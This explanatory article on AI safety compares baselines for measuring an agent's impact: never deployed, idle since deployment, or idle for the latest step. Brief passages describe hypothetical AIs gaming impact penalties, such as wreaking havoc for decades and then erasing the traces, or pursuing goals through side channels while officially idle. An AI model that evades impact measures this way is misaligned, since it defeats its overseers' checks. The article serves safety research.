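# Measuring an Agent's Impact Against Its Absence or Its Inaction

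## What does an agent's impact get compared with?

An agent's impact is the difference between the world as it is and the world as it would have been otherwise. An agent is anything that takes actions that change its surroundings, such as a robot, a trading program or a person. An observer can measure only the actual world. Someone has to imagine or simulate the other, and must decide what "otherwise" means. It could mean that nobody ever put the agent into operation, or that somebody did and the agent then did nothing. Much of the technical writing on this choice comes from research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), where designers wanted to quantify impact so that they could train machines to keep it small.

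Designers want such a number because of how they give machines their goals. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, under a rule that the designer writes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract points for breaking it. But the room also contains sockets to short and walls to damage. Nobody can list every such thing, and the reward gives the robot no reason to protect whatever the designer leaves out.

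*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides what the designer wants into a part about the task and a part about the environment. The task part is fairly easy to write down, since it is the reason for building the machine. The environment part has to cover everything that should stay as it is, and mistakes are far more likely there. Penalising change is a crude stopgap for the environment part. People have already arranged rooms and much else to suit themselves, so an unplanned change is more likely to do harm than good. But the penalty also applies to beneficial changes. A factory controller that found a free way to capture carbon dioxide would lose reward for doing so.

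### The parts of an impact penalty

Most proposals share one form:

reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The subtracted term is the impact penalty. The robot's task reward is the points it earns when the box arrives. The baseline is the imagined or past state of the room that the designer compares with the actual state. The deviation measure, *d*, turns the difference between the two states into a number, and the weight, λ, sets how much that number counts against the task reward.

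A simple deviation measure lists some features of the room, such as the positions of the chairs and the condition of the vase, and adds up their differences from the baseline. In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring lost possibilities instead. The simplest version of their measure counts the states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can no longer reach from the actual state. A chair that the robot has shifted adds nothing to the count if the robot can push it back, while a broken vase rules out every future arrangement of the room that includes an intact vase. Both measures depend heavily on how the designer describes the room. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a spinning fan, which one description treats as a constant feature and another as continual change.

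The weight determines how much reward the robot will give up to leave things alone. If it is zero, the robot breaks the vase. If it is very high, the robot stands still, because moving the box is also a change. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a weight between these, so that a robot walks around a vase but still breaks eggs when asked for an omelette. A ban on all irreversible acts would rule out the omelette however large the reward for it.

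They tested the idea in a small grid game where the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal, loses one point per move, and has a box in its way. The shortest route scores 45 points but pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one scores 43 and keeps the box movable. Without a penalty, the agent takes the shorter route. With the penalty on lost possibilities, it took the longer route at every weight between 0.05 and 2. Two rival penalties, one of which added up differences in position, failed at every weight the experimenters tried.

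That range is wide, but it comes from a toy problem. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers the weight step by step may go directly from a system that does nothing to one that does damage. More recent work, such as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), adjusts the weight while the system runs instead of fixing it in advance.

### The driver in the garage and the driver asleep

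The easiest baseline to compute is the starting state, which is the room as it was when the robot started. But this baseline penalizes the robot for every change in the room, whoever made it. Krakovna and colleagues built a second grid in which a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to someone who would eat it. Agents that used the starting state as their baseline took the sushi off the belt, even though they received no reward for doing so, because the sushi being eaten would have counted as a change from the starting state.

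A better baseline would be the world as it would be now without the agent's contribution. That baseline would include the eaten sushi, and the penalty would apply only to what the agent itself changed. But "without the agent's contribution" can mean more than one thing.

One way to measure another driver's effect on you during your drive to work is to compare the actual world with one in which she never left her garage. Without her, the road would be a little emptier and you would arrive slightly sooner, so her competent driving counts as slightly bad for you. If we remove all the other drivers too, the comparison is with deserted roads, and ordinary traffic counts as a constant loss of your chance to drive as fast as you please.

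Now suppose that the comparison is with a world in which she falls asleep at the wheel. Her car hits others, and you spend the morning in a jam. Measured against that, she does you a large favour every second she stays awake. Nothing about the actual drive differs between the two verdicts. (Most commuters would probably put her effect near zero, because they expected her to drive normally, and neither comparison gives that answer.)

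The two comparisons correspond roughly to the two main candidate baselines in the technical literature. The never-deployed baseline is the world as it would be if nobody had ever deployed the agent. The idle-agent baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had taken only no-ops (actions that stand for doing nothing) since its deployment.

The correspondence is only rough because the two drivers differ both in whether they are on the road and in how long they have been doing nothing. The driver in the garage has been idle since before the trip began, while the sleeper has been idle for a few seconds in a fast-moving car.

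These can differ. If she gets into her car in the morning and then just sits there, she has been idle from the start, and the traffic outside is the same as if she didn't exist. But her colleagues expect her at nine and have not arranged for anyone else to do her work, as they might have if the firm had never hired her. Whether the crash happens depends on when the idling begins. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent that takes over a car from a human driver when the car is already moving, so the car can crash even if the agent is idle for its whole deployment.

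A third baseline, now common in the technical work, is the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had taken a no-op in place of its latest action only. The effects of its earlier actions remain in the baseline, so if the agent is driving a car on a motorway, the baseline is the same car at the same speed with nobody steering.

| Baseline | Is the agent there? | Idle since | The other driver |
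| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never-deployed | No | Does not apply | There is no such driver |
| Idle-agent | Yes | Its deployment | Takes charge of the car and does nothing from then on |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Its latest action | Drives normally until now, then nods off |

The driver who never left her garage could belong in either of the first two rows, depending on whether anyone was relying on her to drive.

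### How one word came to cover both

The published definitions were distinct at first. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein 2015, usually cited as 2017) compared the actual world with one in which the AI "is never successfully turned on in the first place". Which of the two worlds occurs depends on a chance event that determines whether the start signal arrives. An earlier online essay, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, had also aimed for a future that would be roughly the same whether or not anybody turned the AI on.

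Armstrong and Levinstein also saw that a machine can change things merely by being there. They recommended sealing it in a box so that people outside could not tell whether it was running. This was meant to ensure that any visible impact came from the AI's decisions, not its existence, whereas designers usually propose such boxes to stop a machine from acting on the world. The precaution makes sense only if the baseline is the machine's absence. If they had compared the active machine with an idle one, it would have existed in both worlds, so its existence would not have counted as impact.

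Amodei and colleagues suggested an idle-agent baseline, which compares the future under the robot's actual behaviour with the future under a very passive policy, such as standing in place and moving nothing. They noted that this baseline has its own problem, because a robot that abruptly stops while carrying a heavy box is hardly being passive. They therefore proposed replacing "do nothing" with behaviour the designer already knows to be safe, even if it does the task badly.

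So by 2017 there were two proposals with different reference worlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), which introduces a set of small test environments, reviews both proposals and describes them both as measuring side effects against an "inaction" baseline in which the agent does nothing. Later in the same paragraph, it explains the outcome of inaction as the final state of the environment if nobody had ever deployed the agent.

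Krakovna and colleagues adopted the word a year later. They accurately described Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline as the state the environment would be in if nobody had deployed the agent. They then offered a second definition, the state that would follow if the agent had kept to some safe default policy, and used the name "inaction baseline" for both.

Their calculations, however, had to use either the agent's absence or its inaction. In the worked examples of their appendix, the baseline is the state that results when the agent takes a no-op. The baseline for one of the penalties in their experiments must also have included an idle agent. That penalty adds up differences in four numbers, and two of them are the agent's own coordinates on the grid, which would have no values in a world without the agent.

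Inaction is easier to compute than absence because the simulator can run a no-op like any other action, whereas removing the agent means building a second environment. The substitution did no harm in these grids because nobody in them changes plans in response to the agent's presence. For example, the person at the end of the belt eats the sushi whether or not an idle agent is standing there.

Lindner and colleagues note the discrepancy in a footnote. Their main text credits Armstrong and Levinstein with the inaction baseline and explains it as an agent that does nothing. The footnote adds that the original definition was the state without any deployment, which is "slightly different" because "the mere presence of the agent can influence the environment". Their own formulas use a policy that always takes the no-op, starting from either the initial state or the previous one. "Slightly" is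 reasonable for a cleaning robot alone in a room, but much less safe to assume for a driver whose colleagues are waiting for her. The footnote gives no way to estimate the difference in a given case.

Papers have continued to merge absence and inaction since the correction. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which uses the stepwise version for its own penalty, describes the ordinary inaction baseline as the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) says that the side-effects literature typically compares outcomes with a baseline, often a scenario in which the agent takes no action. Both descriptions fit a world where the agent was never deployed as well as one where it was deployed but did nothing.

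## How is a world in which the agent was never deployed defined?

The phrase "without the agent" is too vague to calculate with because it doesn't specify when the agent went missing, why, or whether anybody noticed. Armstrong and Levinstein made the idea precise by tying the agent's absence to a small physical event that could have happened. Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy later defined it more directly, with separate rules for how the world changes when there is no agent in it.

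### A signal that may not arrive

Armstrong and Levinstein begin with a finished AI that is switched off. A signal sent down a wire starts it, but part of the route passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. If the signal gets through, the AI starts, which they call event X. If the gas blocks the signal, the AI stays off, which they call not-X.

The definition also requires a probability distribution, P, over all the ways the world might go. Conditioning P on X gives the futures to expect once the AI is running, and conditioning it on not-X gives those to expect if the signal was lost in the gas. The AI's impact is the difference between the two, summarised by a number R that replaces the deviation measure in the penalty formula. The AI calculates R from its own estimates.

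An earlier online essay, *Reduced impact AI*, explains why it helps to define the agent's absence by a physical event such as a blocked signal. A program that has to imagine its own non-existence could infer that it must exist, since it is doing the imagining. That argument doesn't apply to a blocked signal, which is an ordinary physical situation, and a program that can simulate physics can work out what would follow from it.

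The chance of a blocked signal can be as small as the designer likes, provided it isn't zero. A conditional probability is a ratio: the probability of rain given not-X is the probability of rain and not-X together, divided by the probability of not-X. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a million and it rains on three days in ten. Rain and a blocked signal then occur together with a probability of 0.3 in a million, and dividing by one in a million gives 0.3. If the gas blocked one signal in a billion, the answer would still be 0.3. Only a perfectly reliable wire would spoil the calculation, because it would mean dividing by zero. This is convenient, since people who have built an AI presumably want it to start. (They might also just press the button again after a failure, a complication that *Humans get different counterfactuals* tries to design away.)

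Armstrong and Levinstein use conditional probability for simplicity, and they concede in a footnote that it may be the wrong tool. On this evidential reading, conditioning on not-X means considering everything one would expect on learning that the signal had failed, including things the failure didn't cause. Suppose the wire ran through an ordinary building and failed only during power cuts. Anyone who learned that the signal had failed would expect the building to be dark. The lights would be on in the X worlds and off in the not-X worlds, so an AI that had done nothing would seem to have a large impact. On a causal reading, one imagines interrupting the signal while holding everything else up to that moment fixed, so the lights stay on in both worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein allow that a designer who cares about the causal consequences of X may prefer a reading of this kind.

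The gas removes most of the difference, because a random fluctuation in a small volume of gas is evidence of very little else. Real decisions not to deploy something are evidence of more. A manager who cancels a launch usually has a reason, such as a failed test or a shortage of money, so these problems are more common in worlds where launches are cancelled.

### Comparing cells instead of worlds

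Even with X and not-X defined, a direct comparison between complete worlds fails. A complete description of a world includes whether the signal got through, so every world has a probability of zero under one of the two conditions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Because one of them is always zero, the divergence is infinite whether the AI makes a single paperclip or turns the planet into paperclips. Armstrong and Levinstein mention other measures that stay finite, but leave open whether any of them would work.

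Most differences between complete worlds are also of no interest. Switching on any machine moves atoms, and the disturbance spreads. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the morning of a very close election. He votes for Alice partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but many other small events that morning might have had one too, and Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count it as high impact.

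Their remedy is coarse-graining. They describe each world by a list of chosen variables and treat all worlds that agree on the whole list as the same. They suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values form a cell. A cell can contain worlds in which the AI started alongside worlds in which it didn't, so its probability can be above zero under both conditions. The penalty is the largest gap that any cell shows:

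R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|

Here V is a full set of values, one for each variable, and the maximum runs over all such sets.

For example, suppose the air pressure in Dhaka can be high or low, the Shanghai market can close up or down, and all four combinations are equally likely without the AI. The table gives made-up probabilities for three AIs.

| Pressure, market | Signal blocked | AI that makes a few paperclips | AI that props up the market | AI that trades on the weather |
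| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High, up | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| High, down | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Low, up | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Low, down | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| R | | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

In the last column, the pressure is still high half the time and the market still rises half the time, so checking either variable alone would find nothing. But the two now move together, and R detects this. The voter's breakfast scores close to zero because, if the AI can't predict how he will vote, its estimate of Alice's chances is about the same with X as without.

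Armstrong and Levinstein want a varied list of millions or billions of variables, because an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing at least one of them. The list can include variables nobody cares about, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. The variables can also be defined roughly. The Shanghai stock exchange figures could be defined as whatever comes down a particular cable, even if in some worlds the exchange doesn't exist and the cable carries noise. But a variable must not directly reveal whether the AI started. The AI's own electricity consumption is unsuitable because it would differ between X and not-X however little the AI did, while the consumption of the whole county would probably hide that difference.

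Adding variables to the list can shrink R even when the AI's effect stays the same. Suppose an AI guarantees that the market rises and affects nothing else. With two variables, the probability of each cell changes by 0.25. With twenty-one variables of the same kind, there are about two million cells, and the probability of each changes by only about one in two million. R is then close to zero, although the AI controls the market just as much as before. R stays large only if the AI makes some particular combination of values likely. Adding up the gaps over all the cells would avoid this, but then a billion imperceptible shifts could add up to a heavy penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum might also work, but they don't choose one.

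In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) repeat an older objection to lists of large physical objects. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have unbalanced the Earth very slightly, and that within a billion years the planets will be noticeably out of position. Measured by displaced mass, killing everybody would then add almost nothing to its impact. They conclude that the variables have to reflect what people value. This weakens one attraction of the approach, which was that designers would not have to spell out human values. Another measure from Armstrong and Levinstein goes some way towards reflecting those values. It uses a large collection of utility functions, each scoring how good a world is, and takes the largest change in expected score that the news of X makes to any of them.

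### Traces in fifty years' time

Another measure from the same paper needs no list of variables and equates low impact with leaving no trace. If no evidence remains of whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little effect on the world.

The version in *Reduced impact AI* is more detailed. Take a thin slice of the future, fifty years on, and let S be all the information in it, down to the slightly blurred position and velocity of every particle. Let B be the background knowledge available before the AI started. The evidence that S contains about the AI is then the ratio

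P(S | X, B) / P(S | not-X, B)

A ratio close to 1 means that S is about as likely whether or not the AI ran. A ratio of 10 means that S is ten times as likely if the AI ran, so an observer who first put the chance that it ran at 50 per cent would put it at about 91 per cent after seeing S.

The AI estimates what an idealised version of itself would conclude from this examination if it had unlimited computing time and the whole of S, then chooses the action that keeps the expected ratio low. No human has to carry out the examination, and there might be no humans left to do it. Without a task, the AI would effectively do nothing, so the designer adds a task and weighs it against the ratio.

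Armstrong and Levinstein worried that an ideal observer who could study every particle might always detect even a discreet AI. They therefore give the observer a random sample of S and increase its size until the expected ratio, or its inverse, passes 10. An AI that has rebuilt the planet might be detected after a thousandth of the data, and one that has made a few paperclips only after nine-tenths. They set R equal to the fraction of S sampled, which cannot be right for a penalty, because the paperclip maker would lose more reward than the destructive AI. Setting R to one minus the fraction would correct this, giving the destructive AI an R of 0.999 and the paperclip maker an R of 0.1.

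A reader of the essay objected that a very capable AI could run amok for forty-nine years and spend the fiftieth putting everything back. This would be very hard, because the AI would have to recreate people with false memories of the missing decades and overtake light that had left the Earth years earlier. The reply in the discussion was to lengthen the slice of time and use more precise data further from the Earth. This makes the restoration much harder, but the penalty still depends on the evidence of what the AI did, and removing that evidence doesn't undo forty-nine years of somebody's suffering.

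The same feature makes the measure heavily penalize harmless publicity. A newspaper report that the AI had started counts as a trace, and so does every conversation about it. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the mere fact that an AI had done something might affect economic policy, philosophy and later AI development, which is part of the reason for hiding the machine in a closed room.

The definition has to be changed if the AI is meant to tell people something. In the essay's example, governments have built a laser on the moon to vaporise an approaching comet, and they need an AI to tell them where to aim it. Saving the planet is an enormous impact, so the essay exempts the message by comparing a world in which the AI sent the coordinates with one in which the AI was off and fluctuations in a gas happened to type the same coordinates. But anyone who received correct coordinates from a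 machine that was supposed to be off would conclude that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had turned it on. Not-X would no longer mean that the AI was absent. Daniel Dewey pointed this out, and the final formula specifies that the gas produced the message.

### A separate matrix for no agent

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, defines the agent's absence without using the wire. It uses a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model in reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition matrix for each action. Each matrix gives the probability of moving from any state to any other when the agent takes that action. The paper adds a separate matrix, P∅, for when nobody has deployed the agent, because being absent isn't one of the agent's actions.

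Earlier work mostly used the matrix for the no-op instead. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a revised version of the paper with the sushi belt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume that a no-op has the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. Even if that is true, a machine that is off for one step is still present in the environment. Naiff and Goel restate Armstrong and Levinstein's measures for the same kind of model and replace not-X with the no-op. With P∅ in the model, anyone who believes that an idle agent is equivalent to an absent one has to make that assumption explicit by setting P∅ equal to the no-op matrix.

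The agent becomes available in what Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call the contemporary state. From there, P∅ generates the states S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on that would follow without it, and the baseline value is the expected worth of that sequence:

V∅ = E[r\*(S₁) + γ r\*(S₂) + γ² r\*(S₃) + …]

The function r\* scores each state by the designer's real preferences, which may differ from the reward the agent was built to collect. The discount factor γ is a number below one that makes later states count for less. An agent is beneficial if it achieves more than V∅ and detrimental if it achieves less. The factory controller that captured carbon dioxide for free would therefore achieve more than V∅, whereas an impact penalty would count against it.

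A robot that knocks over a vase performs below the baseline value without causing a catastrophe, so the paper adds a lower reference point called the orthogonal value. This is the value of a sequence of states unrelated to anyone's preferences, such as one drawn at random. The further an agent's performance falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value, the more catastrophic it is.

The worked example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares that wraps around at the edges. The designer wants the state to be near one square and far from another, and the people in the model have already brought it fairly close to the first. If no agent arrives, they keep going, with an 80 per cent chance at each step of moving it one square closer until it gets there. The baseline value is about 7.8. Roughly 4.1 of that reflects how good the current state is, and 3.7 comes from the improvements people go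 on to make. The orthogonal value is zero. An agent that scored 5 would be detrimental despite its positive score, because it would fall below the baseline.

The same numbers also give a score for an idle agent. Once deployed, the agent decides where the state goes, and one of its five actions is to stay put. If it always stayed put, the state would never leave its starting square and the score would be about 4.1. By the paper's definition, this agent is detrimental and nearly halfway to the orthogonal value, although all it did was stop other people from improving things. The grid is a toy example chosen to make the sums easy. In the paper's other example, set in Minecraft, a human player keeps building alongside the AI, so an idle AI would do much less harm.

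Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy nevertheless describe reference values based on a no-op as "akin to" their baseline value. They distinguish their work from research on side effects by how the baseline is used. That research uses a baseline to measure impact and restrain an agent, while they use theirs to judge how well the agent performed. They also consider a proposal in which the agent always hands the decision back to a human to be closely related. "Akin" is reasonable for the Minecraft example, but in the grid the two values differ, at 4.1 and 7.8.

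In an earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) were less careful. Their reference point was contemporary value, the best result available to a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained neural network is the typical example of such a policy. They also treated contemporary value as the value of the designer's position before any AI arrives. In one example, an electricity provider may use a coding agent to run its grid, and they state that if the agent becomes available but does nothing, the provider retains the contemporary value. They therefore assign the same value to having an untrained agent, an idle agent or no agent at all. This is plausible for the electricity provider as long as it has kept the people who ran the grid before.

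### What the state has to record

P∅ is a fixed table whose probabilities depend only on the current state, but people's behaviour also depends on what they expect. Suppose one county has ordered a program that dispatches ambulances at night, and the staff believe it is already running, although nobody has started it. The neighbouring county has never heard of the program. Both counties have the same number of dispatchers at their desks, the same ambulances and the same calls waiting. The chance that somebody picks up a call within the next minute is 0.9 in the neighbouring county but 0.2 in the first, because the staff there are leaving the phones to the program.

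If the state records only calls, staff and vehicles, the two counties are in the same state, and P∅ has one row for both. No single number in that row can be right for both counties, and an average of 0.55 would be wrong for each. If the designer adds an entry to the state for whether the staff expect the program, each county has its own row, which can hold the correct number. The table can then also include the chance that the staff notice the silence and stop expecting the program.

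So one fixed matrix can represent people's expectations, but only if the state records them. The formalism allows this, because *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* extends its definitions to environments in which the agent sees only part of the state, and expectations could be in the part it can't see. The paper also treats the matrix as uncertain, but only in the sense that the designer doesn't know which matrix is the true one, and every candidate has one row per state. In practice, expectations are easy to leave out of the state. In the Minecraft example, a state consists of the contents of every block in the world and the players' positions and orientations, so two players who expect different things from the AI can be in the same state.

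Armstrong and Levinstein don't have this difficulty, since their worlds are complete and include whatever is in people's heads. But nobody can describe such a world in full.

### Three ways to be absent

Both constructions start with an agent already built. In one, the start signal fails, and in the other, the designer "produces an agent and decides whether or not to deploy it". But an agent could also be absent because nobody ever built it, or because it is running somewhere with no connection to the people concerned.

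Suppose the first county spent a year and $2 million on its dispatching program, which is due to start on June 1. Two of the six night dispatchers retired during that year, and the county didn't replace them. Once the program is running, ambulances take an average of seven minutes to arrive.

If nobody had built the program, the county would have hired two new dispatchers and would still have most of the money. Six people would be on duty on June 1, and the average wait would be eight minutes.

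If the county had built the program and never switched it on, it would still have spent the money, four people would be on duty, and the average wait would be twelve minutes.

The program might also be running in a contractor's laboratory, where it handles recorded calls and has no line to any ambulance. It is switched on, but nowhere that matters to the callers. The average wait in the county is again twelve minutes. But the program does well on the recordings, the neighbouring county reads the results, and it orders a copy. That order doesn't happen in a world where the program has never run, because nobody knows whether it works. (This isn't an idle agent either. An idle program would be connected to the phones on June 1 and would let them ring.)

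The program therefore saves one minute per call compared with never having been built, and five minutes compared with never having been switched on. It also saves five minutes compared with running only in the laboratory, but in that comparison the neighbour's order does not count as one of its effects, because the order would have happened anyway.

Papers in this literature sometimes describe the agent as never built, although in the mathematics it was built. Armstrong and Levinstein caption not-X in one diagram as the point "where there is no AI", and *Reduced impact AI* defines "The AI never existed" as not-X together with the background knowledge B. But B covers everything up to the start signal, including the year of construction and the two retirements. A designer who wanted a world in which nobody built the program would have to use an earlier chance event, such as the county's original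 order going missing in the post. The comparison would then count everything that the county and the contractor did because of the order as part of the program's impact.

The right choice depends on the purpose. A manager deciding on May 31 whether to start the program can no longer change the spending or the retirements, and should compare running the program with leaving it off. An auditor who wants to know whether the county should have bought the program should compare what happened with the world in which nobody built it. By that comparison, the county paid $2 million to save one minute per call.

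## When does an idle agent leave the world different from an absent one?

The no-agent matrix P∅ describes how the world changes when nobody has deployed the agent. The idle-agent baseline needs a different matrix. Doing nothing is one of the agent's possible actions, and like any other action it has its own transition matrix. Call it N. To find the baseline, start from s₀, the state of the world at the moment of deployment, and apply N once for every step since then:

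idle-agent baseline after t steps = Nᵗ(s₀)

never-deployed baseline after t steps = P∅ᵗ(s₀)

Because chance plays a part, the result is usually a range of possible states, each with a probability. Naiff and Goel define the idle-agent baseline this way. Their notation is easy to misread because they write ∅ for the no-op, while *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses the same symbol for the agent's absence.

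N depends on what the designer counts as doing nothing. Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string as the no-op for a program that outputs text. For a car, the no-op could hold the steering wheel at its current angle or let it return to the centre. Both choices have the same effect on a straight road, but in a bend they send the car to different places.

In the sushi grid that Krakovna and colleagues built, the conveyor belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions. A no-op counts as an action, so the belt keeps moving while the agent is idle. If a programmer deleted the agent, the belt would stop, whereas in a restaurant without a robot it would keep moving. The programmer therefore has to write P∅, which describes how the world behaves without the agent, separately.

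### When the two baselines agree

The two baselines are the same if both worlds start in the same state and if N and P∅ give the same probabilities for what happens next in every state an idle agent's world can reach.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Both worlds start in s₀, and the two matrices have the same row for s₀, so each state has the same probability in both worlds after one step. The matrices also have the same rows for all the states that are possible by then, so the probabilities still match after two steps, and so on for every later step. The matrices can differ by any amount in states that are never reached. For example, if a parked warehouse robot makes a difference only during a fire, when it blocks an exit, the baselines agree for as long as a fire is impossible.

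For this to work, the state has to leave out the robot. Otherwise the two worlds would differ at the start because only one contains it. The robot's influence belongs in N. If it is parked in a doorway, people have a lower chance of getting through under N than under P∅. The state also has to include what people believe, as it did for the two counties' ambulance dispatchers.

If the matrices differ in a state that can occur, then with some probability the two worlds have different histories. They may still look the same later. Somebody who has to walk around the parked robot arrives a minute late, and by evening the warehouse may be exactly as it would have been. A penalty that compares only the evening states would then be zero.

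Agreement is easy to arrange in a toy problem. In the grid where Krakovna and colleagues' agent pushes a box, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so the starting state, the idle world and the world without an agent are all alike. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* gets agreement by design in a more elaborate setting. A "master" AI, which cannot act on the world directly, writes the program for a "disciple" AI. A random event decides whether anyone copies the program across, and the disciple starts only if the program isn't empty. A master that wants its disciple to do nothing can leave the program empty, and the disciple then never starts. (The master exists either way, so the comparison cannot show what difference it makes.)

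Outside such cases the two worlds match only approximately at best, and small differences add up. Suppose that in any given minute there is at most a one in a thousand chance that the idle agent's presence changes what happens next. After an hour, the chance that it has changed anything is at most 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 6 per cent, so the probability of any event differs between the two worlds by at most about 6 percentage points. After a day the limit is about 76 percentage points, which is too loose to be of much use. Rare interference is therefore not enough to justify treating an idle agent as an absent one over a long period.

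### How an agent can matter without acting

The most obvious difference is physical. An idle robot takes up floor space, and an idle server uses electricity and gives off heat. One reader of the online essay *The mathematics of reduced impact* objected that a "null action" leaves many details unspecified, including the radiation from the AI's circuits and the timing of its display. An AI could use these to pursue its goals while officially doing nothing, and in a chaotic world even tiny disturbances can grow large.

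Another reader replied that the penalty depends on what the AI predicts. If the AI cannot tell whether a flicker in its circuits will cause a storm or prevent one, it will give the storm about the same probability with or without the flicker. This answer works well for the unpredictable effects of a warm server, but not for a blocked doorway, whose effects are easy to predict. It also gets weaker as the AI gets better at predicting. Lindner and colleagues similarly argue that the more accurately an agent can foresee the consequences of its actions, the more differences from the baseline it will find, most of which don't matter to anyone.

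An idle agent can also change the world because people know it exists. When a company announces a working AI, the news may move share prices and prompt rival projects before the AI has done anything. *The mathematics of reduced impact* calls the social impact of a successful deployment "a somewhat tricky point" and sets it aside. It suggests that designers could commit to running a million different experiments, so that no single one would matter much, and it expects the difficulty to fade once such AIs are in general use. General use does seem likely to reduce the effect of novelty, but it also makes people more likely to depend on these AIs, so it matters more if one is idle.

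This dependence works through what people believe. In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith use the term "epistemic side effects" for unintended changes to what others know or believe, and observe that earlier research had concentrated on physical damage, such as broken vases. In *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023), they add that these effects matter most when several agents share an environment and each sees only part of it. In one of their examples, somebody picks up car keys and an onlooker concludes that the person is going out.

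Picking up keys is an action, but with an idle agent, the belief may come from a memo that management sent before the agent was switched on. An impact penalty that uses the idle-agent baseline cannot detect the consequences of this belief, because the baseline includes the same memo and belief. Changes that the agent didn't cause, such as the eaten sushi, also happen if it does nothing, but some changes that happen when it does nothing would not happen if it were absent.

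The most direct reason for a difference is that the agent controls something. Lindner and colleagues give the case of an agent that takes over a moving car. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres a second on a straight road, 60 metres before a bend. If the agent takes only no-ops, the car reaches the bend in two seconds and goes straight on. Without the agent, the driver would have kept hold of the wheel and taken the bend.

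The car, the road and the speed are the same in both worlds, and the only difference is who has the wheel. N and P∅ therefore disagree from the moment of the handover. Nobody has to be mistaken about anything for this to happen. Even a driver who realises at once that the agent is doing nothing may not be able to take the wheel back in two seconds. (If the driver had already let go before the agent failed to start, the car would leave the road without an agent too, so it matters when the absence begins.)

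Lindner and colleagues use the case to show that inaction isn't always safe, even when the baseline starts at deployment. A cleaning robot can usually do nothing without hurting anyone, unlike a machine in continuous control of a vehicle. Like Amodei and colleagues, they consider replacing the no-op with a policy known to be safe, but they warn that designing one can take a long time and isn't always feasible. They regard the general problem as open. A sensible baseline for a car would be to steer along its lane until somebody takes over, but that requires the car to act.

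Control also explains why an idle agent scores so much lower than no agent in the grid from *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. An agent that is the only one able to steer a car can wreck it by doing nothing. The same paper considers an AI in Minecraft that picks its actions at random. It would perform only slightly worse than no AI, since random moves do little damage. An agent that controls very little can therefore be active and still leave the world almost as if it were absent.

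### A hospital example

In an invented example, 100 patients in a hospital deteriorate each year in a way that staff can treat if they catch it in time. The hospital is considering a monitoring agent that reads patients' vital signs and raises an alarm when someone gets worse.

| Situation | Patients caught, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| No agent | 90 |
| Idle agent that staff believe is watching | 60 |
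| Idle agent that staff know to be idle from the start | 90 |
| Good agent | 96 |
| Faulty agent | 78 |

Without an agent, the nurses make frequent rounds and catch 90 of the patients. If they believe an agent is watching, they make fewer rounds and wait for alarms. When the agent is idle, the alarms never come, and the nurses catch only 60. If they know from the start that it is idle, they keep to their usual rounds and catch 90 again. The equipment on the walls is the same in both idle cases, so the nurses' belief accounts for all 30 extra missed patients.

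The difference that an agent makes to the number of patients caught is the sum of two parts:

total effect = activity effect + presence effect

(actual − absent) = (actual − idle) + (idle − absent)

The activity effect is the difference between the actual world and the idle-agent world, and the presence effect is the difference between the idle-agent world and the never-deployed world. The equation is always true, because the idle figure is added once and subtracted once. If the idle agent is one that staff believe is watching, the presence effect is 60 − 90 = −30, and the results are:

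| | Activity effect | Presence effect | Total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good agent | 96 − 60 = +36 | −30 | +6 |
| Faulty agent | 78 − 60 = +18 | −30 | −12 |

The good agent is an improvement by either comparison, catching 36 more patients a year than if it were idle and 6 more than if it were absent. The faulty agent is harmful compared with absence and helpful compared with idleness. The hospital would have caught 12 more patients a year if it had never installed it, but would catch 18 fewer if somebody now switched it off without telling the nurses. An engineer deciding whether to switch it off tonight needs the figure of 18, and another hospital considering buying the same system needs the figure of 12.

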